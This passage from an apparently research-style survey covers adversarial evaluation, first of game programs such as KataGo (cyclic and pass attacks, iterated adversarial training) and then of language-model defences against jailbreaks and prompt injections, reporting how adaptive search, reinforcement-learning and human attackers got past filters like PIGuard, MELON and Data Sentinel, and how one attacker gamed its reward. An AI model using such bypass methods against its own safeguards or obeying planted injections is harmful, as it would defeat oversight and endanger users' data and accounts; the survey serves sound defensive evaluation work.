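Local best response works only for poker, whereas Timbers and colleagues designed their trained attacker for almost any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At each decision, their attacker samples the opponent's hidden cards using the exact probabilities that the opponent's policy implies. It then simulates play from there, guided by a neural network that suggests actions and estimates who will win. After several hundred simulations it acts, favouring the actions that the search explored most. The training program then adjusts the network to predict both which actions the search favoured and the final result, and the process repeats with the improved network.

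They tested the method in two games small enough for an exact answer: Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. When the attacker stored separate estimates for every situation, it found 97% of a random player's true exploitability in Liar's Dice and more than 99% in Leduc. With a neural network, which a large game requires, it found between 86% and 97%, depending on the game and the opponent. The lowest result was against the random player in Leduc, even though that game has only 936 distinct situations for players to learn. In their larger poker experiments, the attacker missed nearly a third of a very simple player's exploitability, so accurate results in small games can't be used to correct estimates in large ones.

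A trained attacker is a poor substitute for the exact calculation wherever that calculation is possible. In Leduc, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the trained attacker took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. In chess and Go, each attack used 68 specialised processors for a day. The attacker also needs to track the probability of every hidden hand, which is impractical in games with very many possible hands.

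In Go, the team trained its own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play. Even without looking ahead, this version won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The trained attacker still beat it reliably. The attacker took longer to find the weakness when the defender had more time to search, but it found the weakness at every search setting the team tried.

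The attacker won because of how the computer scored the game. It kept playing until the board was nearly full, and then both sides passed, which ends the game. The defender's network predicted a certain win for the defender. Human players would have agreed, because they would first have removed the attacker's dead stones, those that could not avoid capture. Most Go software does not remove dead stones. The researchers' best guess is that the defender had seen such positions only at the very start of its self-play training and had since lost the ability to predict how they end. In one game its search found that passing was probably a mistake, but only after it had put so much weight on passing that the defender passed anyway.

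Whether this counts as a break depends on which rules the evaluators meant to test. The wins were legal under the rules the software enforced, and nothing in the program's perfect record against Pachi and GNU Go had suggested they were possible. A Go player would attribute them to a misunderstanding about scoring and learn little from them about the program's skill. The same dispute arose again over attacks on KataGo, a stronger Go program.

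### Exact answers overturn a belief about training

For years, researchers who trained programs for games with hidden information mostly avoided plain self-play, because a learner in a cyclic game can keep cycling through the same strategies forever. They preferred methods with mathematical guarantees. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones, and double oracle trains it against the best mixture of them. Counterfactual regret minimisation adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. The guarantees hold for exact versions of these methods, but it was less clear how well they carried over to neural networks.

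There was little evidence for this preference. Most papers either measured exact exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc or compared programs in larger games by playing them against each other. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast code to calculate exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million distinct situations. One is a version of Liar's Dice. The others are forms of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves.

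They then tested seven training methods, trying each with 50 combinations of settings in each game and running each combination three times. They gave the five best combinations ten fresh runs each, so that a lucky first result would not decide the outcome. That made 7,000 runs in all.

None of the methods built on the older guarantees beat the generic ones, and most were far behind. The generic methods shift a policy in small steps towards actions that have scored well, with a bonus for staying unpredictable. On the scale used here, an exploitability of 1 means the worst opponent always wins. At least half of the settings tried with PSRO, a well-known form of double oracle, gave an exploitability above 0.98 in all four board games. One of the generic methods, by an approximate measure, reached about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one form of hidden Hex.

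Earlier researchers had probably used poor settings for the generic methods. These methods worked best with an unpredictability bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or less. Without an exact measure, researchers had difficulty telling whether a method was bad or only badly tuned.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are very similar, they tested only one version of each older method, and longer training might have changed the ranking of the methods. They also expected the generic methods to win and tuned the competitors themselves, so they published every run. Still, their results contradict the belief that generic methods fail in such games.

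### Exact checks in 2026

Researchers have since used these games as a standard test, but there is still no equivalent for the largest games. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, propose a training method that reduces the random noise in estimates of how good each action was. In three of the mid-sized games, its exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every rival method they tuned. For the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu and for no-limit hold'em, they could report only match results. Across a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot, their program won an average of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Given what the local probe won from the 2016 version, a narrow win over Slumbot is almost no evidence of how the new program would do against its worst opponent.

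Another approach is to build a large game around a small one. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette et al., 2026) takes simple card games and replaces each choice with a walk across a grid, where the square the player reaches determines the card-game action. Training becomes much harder because the player has to learn to navigate the grid, but the researchers can still convert any policy into one for the original card game and calculate its exploitability there. This tests whether a training method can handle long games, although the strategic problem is still small.

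In 2026, Li and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in three small games for game-playing programs generated by language models. The programs have to guess the opponent's hidden cards or dice before searching ahead, and one version of the guessing code uses the opponent's actions as clues. Using this version raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice, because a worst-case opponent can choose actions that make the clues misleading. The team also compared programs by tournament in more than 400 games, and in most of them such a weakness would show up only if another program in the pool happened to exploit it.

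### Whether matches and exploitability give the same ranking

Studies that measured both exploitability and results in direct play disagree about whether the two match. Rudolph and colleagues found similar patterns in both. The generic methods matched or beat the others in direct play, and the methods with very high exploitability also lost badly. However, they used exploitability to choose which policies would play, so the two rankings were not fully independent. The gaps between good and bad methods were also so large that almost any competent opponent would have revealed them.

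The competition poker programs were much closer to one another in direct play, and their direct results no longer matched how much they could lose to a worst-case opponent. In limit hold'em, where those losses were computed exactly, Moravčík and colleagues describe no discernible relationship between the two. In no-limit hold'em, Act1 and Slumbot finished within 20 of each other, a statistical tie, but the probe's best results against them differ by 718. (The paper's text gives the difference as 1,300.) The no-limit case is weaker evidence than it looks, because both of the probe's results are lower bounds, and a better probe might improve more against Act1 than against Slumbot.

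Matches therefore seem able to separate a sound system from a hopeless one, but not to rank good systems by their worst case. Exploitability cannot replace matches for predicting how a system will do against ordinary opponents. A player that always folds is less exploitable than Slumbot, yet Slumbot would win chips from it on most hands.

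## Attackers trained against superhuman Go programs

Go is far too large for the exact calculation, so nobody knows the worst-case score of a strong Go program. Researchers can only train attackers and measure how far they lower the program's score. Their main target has been KataGo, a free program that was the strongest publicly available when this work began. KataGo learned by self-play, meaning against copies of itself, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat that attacker.

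KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search explores likely continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit. With one visit per move, KataGo plays from the network alone, at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

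### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues call the tested system the victim and their training method victim-play. The attacker repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. The attacker has grey-box access, meaning it can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read the weights, the numbers that make up the network. During a game, it can only place stones or pass.

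An ordinary self-play program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. This assumption is correct in self-play but badly wrong for an attacker playing KataGo, so Wang and colleagues changed the search. When the attacker's search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from the resulting probabilities. On its own turns, it favours moves that have turned out well so far and promising moves that it has hardly tried. The attacker uses 600 visits per move.

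The attacker's network is much smaller than KataGo's and starts with random weights. At first it would lose almost every game to the full program and learn slowly, so the researchers used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has published versions from its whole training history. The attacker started against an early version and moved on to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%. When it reached the newest network, the researchers raised the threshold to 75% and increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The approximate best response of Timbers and colleagues works in much the same way, but their attacker faced a private copy of AlphaZero that may not have been superhuman.

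### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo network without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker secures one corner and leaves scattered stones elsewhere on the board. KataGo predicts a large win and passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo gets no points for areas that still contain the attacker's stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

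Go players could object that the attacker won on a scoring technicality, as with the attack on AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and that they had turned off its optional features for more human-like play. They also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

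They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that had nothing to do with scoring. This attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%, and it often drops only one move before the capture. The attack works equally well without the patch:

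| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, which makes that much search impractical as an everyday defence. Training this attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, although a version saved at 7.6% already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

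The cyclic attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it playing both black and white. On a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The results are non-transitive, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

Simple scripts would not have revealed the weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote four, including one that plays random moves around the edge of the board and one that mirrors the opponent. The edge script won 45% of its games as white against unpatched KataGo without search. No script did well once KataGo searched with four visits, and the scripts almost never won against the patched version.

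### How well the attacker can predict its target

An attacker that plans ahead has to predict how the tested system will reply, so it contains a model of that system. Wang and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of that model matters.

An attacker can predict KataGo's reply with little compute by taking it straight from the network, as if KataGo never searched. This is accurate when KataGo plays with one visit, but gets less accurate as KataGo searches more. The attacker can instead run KataGo's full search each time it needs a reply, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of visits. Even then, it can't predict every move, because KataGo's choices are partly random.

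The pass attacker had trained only against KataGo without search. The researchers then tested it against KataGo with eight visits per move. The attacker won 15.3% of games with the lower-compute prediction and 87.8% with the full simulation. Its network and KataGo's settings were the same in both tests.

The same attacker had won all 160 of its test games when KataGo played without search. With eight visits of search, its win rate fell from 100% to 15%. About 72 of the 85 lost percentage points came from the attacker's wrong prediction, and only about 12 came from KataGo playing better. An evaluator who had only the lower-compute version of the attacker would have seen the total drop and concluded that eight visits of search were an excellent defence.

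The full simulation also uses more computing, but that does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers gave the simpler version more visits for its own search, it planned more thoroughly against the same inaccurate model of its opponent, and its win rate did not rise.

This comparison covers one attack at one search setting. An accurate model of the opponent was not always enough to win. At 16 visits the attacker won only 8% of games even with the full simulation, and at 32 visits it could not beat KataGo at all. This may be because its network was never trained against an opponent that searched.

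An attacker with an inaccurate model of its opponent can still win. The cyclic attacker used the low-compute prediction of KataGo's moves even when KataGo searched with ten million visits. It had trained against versions of KataGo that searched, and it seems to have learned traps that are hard for a search to find. In a sample of its wins at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version of the attacker in games against less search.

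A more accurate model of KataGo would have helped even the cyclic attacker. In one set of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the attacker lost nine, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. When the researchers replayed those five positions and let the attacker simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move every time. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, while one needed 100,000. So even a rough simulation of the target's search can help, with a small fraction of the computation a full one requires.

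Evaluators outside Go often prepare an attack on a substitute for the system they want to judge, such as last month's version, a copy without its filters, or an open model that resembles a closed one. If the attack then fails on the real system, the failure rate alone doesn't show whether the system is robust or the attacker prepared for the wrong target. Evaluators who can give the attacker access to the exact system, including all its settings and filters, should do so before concluding that the defence works. If they can't, the low success rate is a result for an attacker with a poor model of the system, and may be little evidence of how a better-informed attacker would do.

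Wang and colleagues tested whether search protects KataGo. The attacker wins less often as KataGo searches more, but this could be partly because more search makes the attacker's low-compute prediction of KataGo's moves less accurate. To separate the two effects, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, at about 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them, so search does help, but it is not a complete defence. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

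### Patching KataGo and retraining the attacker

In December 2022 Wu began using positional adversarial training on KataGo, starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a known cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original cyclic attacker won none of 400 games against the newest network at 1,600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Rerunning only the published attack would have missed this remaining vulnerability.

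Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed KataGo through another year of this training. They report that retraining took the original attacker from 0% back to 92% against a defended network, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence. The rates were lower when KataGo searched more. These are the results at 4,096 visits per move:

| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
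|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic attacker | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against defended networks | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% |
| May 2024 | The attacker from the row above | 3% |
| May 2024 | Newly retrained | 75% |

The last two rows describe the same network. Between December and May, Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training, which stopped those attacks almost completely. The newly retrained attacker, which made KataGo form a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

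Tseng and colleagues also trained a different kind of attacker, starting from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. The new attacker induces KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture a stone, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it became much weaker beyond about 1,000 visits.

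Defences can increase the computation an attack needs even when they don't stop it. An attacker trained from scratch won 65% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits after about 750 days of computing on one V100, a type of graphics processor. Against the May 2023 network, an attacker that was already expert won only 47% after a further 1,155 days of training. But the computation needed did not keep rising. With only 293 more days of training, the attacker that won 47% against the May 2023 network won 75% against the May 2024 network.

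### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since each patch stopped the attack it was made for, Tseng and colleagues repeated the process for nine rounds to see whether the attacker would stop finding new attacks. In each round of this iterated adversarial training, they first trained KataGo on a mix of 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% self-play games to maintain its general skill. Then they froze KataGo and trained the attacker against it.

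In each round, the defender was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the current attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers from all the earlier rounds, because their games were still in its training data. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the original attacker and the eight successive ones.

The researchers then tested the final defender against attackers it had not trained on. The ninth attacker, trained against this defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers trained two more attackers without using any of the intermediate defenders. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, and the first used only 5% as much computing as the defender. But at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, so the nine rounds had given the defender some protection against these two.

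A defence tested only against the attackers it trained on can look complete because it was trained to beat them. The researchers kept training each defender until its results against the current attacker stopped improving, so a high win rate against that attacker showed only that the training had worked. Adding earlier attackers to the test doesn't help, since the defender trained on those as well. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human would see these as versions of one trick with one answer, capturing the inner group before losing the ring, but the network seems to have learned the particular shapes it was shown.

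A new attacker whose training goes badly can also make a defender look safer than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained on when those defenders used 16 visits or more. Those three defenders looked much safer than the rest, but the ninth attacker later beat all three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier attackers had got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked. It is hard to tell whether an attacker is permanently stuck. The original cyclic attacker, for example, made little progress for several hundred days of computing before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

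The nine attackers in this experiment also took about 18 times as much computing as the nine defenders (5,114 V100-days compared with 282). A developer with a fixed amount of computing will be tempted to give less of it to the attacker, which will weaken the attacker and make the defence look better.

The undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of ordinary games against the final defender at 4,096 visits, more than the ninth attacker's 59%. The defender had lost a little general skill, though it was still far above human level. The attacker's win rate is therefore not remarkable in itself, but the attacker won by capturing rings that an amateur would have saved, which is evidence of a specific flaw in the defender.

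### A different kind of network

KataGo and several other strong programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Such a network might lose track of a group that loops back on itself. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it reached roughly the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

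The new design had the same weakness. The original cyclic attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its general play improved. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring of stones. They add that a much deeper transformer or some other design might do better. They also mention that other researchers found a hybrid of the two designs more resistant to a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

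### Whether the attacker had too much access

Few real opponents could play a million training games against a private copy of their target and run its network at every step. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter objected to headlines about humans defeating Go programs, because the winning strategy had come from a KataGo-style training run that used a large amount of computing power. The commenter also doubted that the attack worked on other programs, but later issued a correction that the weakness seemed common.

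This objection has little force against a claim about the worst case, because a worst-case test lets the attacker consult the policy, and anyone can download KataGo. The attack also assumes that KataGo stays the same from game to game. Most released programs do, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that a system that can update itself during an attack might resist it better.

The objection is stronger when the question is what a real opponent would do to a closed system. In that case, it matters whether an attack made for one system transfers to another. The cyclic attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. It was still predicting replies with KataGo's network, so it had a poor model of both opponents. These win rates are notable because even the best humans almost never beat these programs, but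 as measures of vulnerability they have the same defect as the pass attacker's 15%.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on a public server against a KataGo program that someone else ran, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would be expected to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Although training the attacker required a copy of KataGo, people can use the resulting attack without one.

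The gift attack fails this test. Pelrine managed it when KataGo had one visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The trained gift attacker also won no games against the 2022 KataGo network or the transformer program, even at four visits, so the objection about access seems right for this attack. One of the later cyclic attacks took Pelrine more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, but the attack with the larger ring worked on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

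The weakness was not entirely new. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalled that people first noticed Go programs misjudging ring-shaped groups around 2020 or 2021. Lightvector tested other programs at the time and found that they shared the problem. But rings are rare in normal play, and according to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could force them consistently. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. The attack was irrelevant to predicting how they would fare against KataGo until its publication gave them a method to copy.

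### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the latest that Tseng and colleagues tested. A larger and stronger series had just appeared, but testing it would have required reworking their software. KataGo's public training site lists several newer networks, including one from April 2026 that is now the highest rated. The site's update log includes no test against newly trained attackers, and the May 2024 network seems to be the latest with published results from such a test.

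The site rates networks using about two million games between them, and it includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. According to the site, the ratings may still be somewhat inflated because KataGo networks play only one another. None of the networks is an attacker trained to beat one particular network, so a rising rating doesn't show how a network performs in the worst case. The newer networks may resist cyclic attacks better than the old ones, but every earlier network that researchers attacked with a retrained opponent was vulnerable.

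## Language-model defences tested again by attackers who adapt

Language models allow the same kind of experiment as KataGo. Researchers take a defence whose developers have reported a low attack success rate, leave it unchanged and test it against a different attacker. The attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer has forbidden, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, the kind of attack GPT-Red learned to make, someone other than the user plants text in an email or a bill that may make an AI agent (a model that can use tools) forward private files or pay the wrong account.

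Developers often test a defence with a static attack set, fixed before anyone built or saw the defence, rather than with an attacker that adapts to it. Even automatically optimised attacks can be non-adaptive. In one test in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers optimised injections against an undefended Gemini 2.0, then replayed them with each defence switched on.

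Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which spoiled the signal attackers follow without removing the classifier's errors, and adapted attacks at least partly defeated all seven. Developers then began to run their own adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they selected, so an adaptive test does not guarantee a strong attacker. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without rebuilding it for their own. The new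 attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve published language-model defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

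They used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker uses the model's internals to choose which words to replace. This works less reliably on text than on images, and the team used it against only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that makes five attempts per session, seeing the defended system's response and a score after each. Training then makes its more successful approaches more likely.
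- The search attacker needs no training. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another scores the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best. It may query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but did not know whether a defence was running.

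Some defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. Its fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences in as few as 1% of cases, while the search attacker succeeded in over 95%. RPO, a defensive prompt against jailbreaks, failed against 96% of gradient attacks and 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks.

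Other developers train the model itself on examples of attacks. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. A third approach puts a separate classifier in front of the model to filter out suspicious text. The search attacker got past three of these filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

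The last two defences depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got the protected model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for actions that appear in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without being told about MELON and in 95% when told how it worked.

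Nasr and colleagues warn that these rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They mostly followed each defence's original test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. A closer comparison is possible for the defences they ran on AgentDojo. This table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
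|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly there. Some defences did help against the search attacker when compared with the undefended rows. PIGuard reduced that attacker's success from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But it removed so much harmless text that the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it. Small differences in the table mean little, because the search ran once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs.

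In every scenario of the competition, at least one person succeeded, although most submissions failed. In one task, MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% with no defence to 0.4%, a 96% reduction. The scenario still counts as broken because one success was enough. The search attacker succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people tried, but it had one run at each, while many people made independent attempts.

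A high score from an automated attacker can also be misleading. The reinforcement-learning attacker trained against StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating the target text. This exploits a general tendency of language models and shows little about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Other researchers' attackers

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois, had reached a similar result with far smaller models. It tested eight defences on 100 injection cases, using agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attackers had full access to the agents and defences, and used gradients to optimise extra text for each injection. If the defence included a detector, the text had to evade it as well as make the agent follow the injection. One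 trained detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of those optimised against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those optimised against the Llama agent. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents.

However, the original injections had worked on the undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time, and fully bypassing a defence would only have restored that 9%. The rest of the rise came from a generally stronger attack, so the result reflects the weakness of the original attacks as much as the quality of the defences.

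*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, using the most successful attack of each type for each defence. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low static rates, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded in up to 50% of cases. The size of the gap is uncertain because the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40 that the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset. Even without that selection, a 50% rate in 40 cases could be off by about 15 percentage points.

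*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker much less information. The attacker sees only how often an injection succeeds, not which defence is running or what the user will ask. A language model reads the scores of earlier injections, proposes reasons why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. It does this six times per target. The attacker must also find one text that works for many users' requests, since someone who posts a hotel review cannot rewrite it for each reader.

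Even this attacker found weaknesses that static tests had missed. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of static attacks and 33.4% of AutoDojo's. With Claude Haiku 4.5, no more than 1.8% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded, with or without a defence, so the low rates can't be credited to the defences.

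Ma and colleagues also found that filters fail most often when the user leaves the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection in such a document can look like ordinary data. PIGuard let through 54% of AutoDojo's attacks on these tasks, compared with 17% when the user specified the action and all its details. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases built on four user requests, but two of the three task sets in a second benchmark showed the same pattern.

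### Why training on generated attacks stays narrow

If fixed attacks are too easy, developers can train the defended model on attacks from an adaptive attacker. He et al. tried this with RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. It rewards injections that succeed without disrupting the user's task. Once the attacker finds a phrasing that works, training makes similar phrasings more likely and alternatives less likely. The attacker's output concentrated on two templates, and the defended model mainly learned to resist those. The success rate of one family of attacks left out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

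The training partly carried over. The average success rate of static attacks outside the training data fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. At 40.0%, an adaptive attacker could still find successful attacks without much difficulty.

The defended versions of KataGo had a similar problem when they learned the particular rings they had seen in training. In earlier tests on image classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often left a classifier less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the remaining errors reliably. Nasr and colleagues argue that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only when trained with attacks optimised afresh inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used.

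He and colleagues therefore reward their attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. They also train the defended model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting model. However, He and colleagues chose those attacks themselves, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

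### Training attacker and defender together

Another way to keep the attacks from becoming outdated is to train both sides at once. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender should help with harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with safe information. The attacker is rewarded when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other. The researchers did not reward it for just any bad answer, because it could then earn rewards by making the defender produce gibberish.

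They tested the trained defender on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For the version based on Qwen2.5-7B, these are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | Earlier self-play method | Separate attacker and defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

PAIR and TAP generate readable requests, as the training attacker did, while GCG uses gradients to build text that is often gibberish. The improvement over the earlier method disappears against GCG, so here too protection was strongest against attacks like those in training.

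To test whether the attacker's learning mattered, Paulus and colleagues repeated the training with an attacker that never became better at jailbreaking. On HarmBench's ready-made attacks, the success rate was 5.1%, close to the 4.7% with a learning attacker. On WildJailbreak, another set of fixed jailbreaks, it was 16.6%, compared with 8.5%. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B also became less useful, complying with only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%. Since the researchers ran PAIR, TAP and GCG at their default settings, an attacker adapted to this defence might do better.

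The earlier method in the table is self-play in the strict sense, where one model both attacks and defends. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that the method improved safety by 17.33% more than training the defender against a static attacker. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender, and that sharing one network can teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks. At a larger scale, Wallace and colleagues observed that GPT-Red moved to new strategies as the defending models learned to resist its earlier ones. The defenders also became more robust in tests that were not part of their training.

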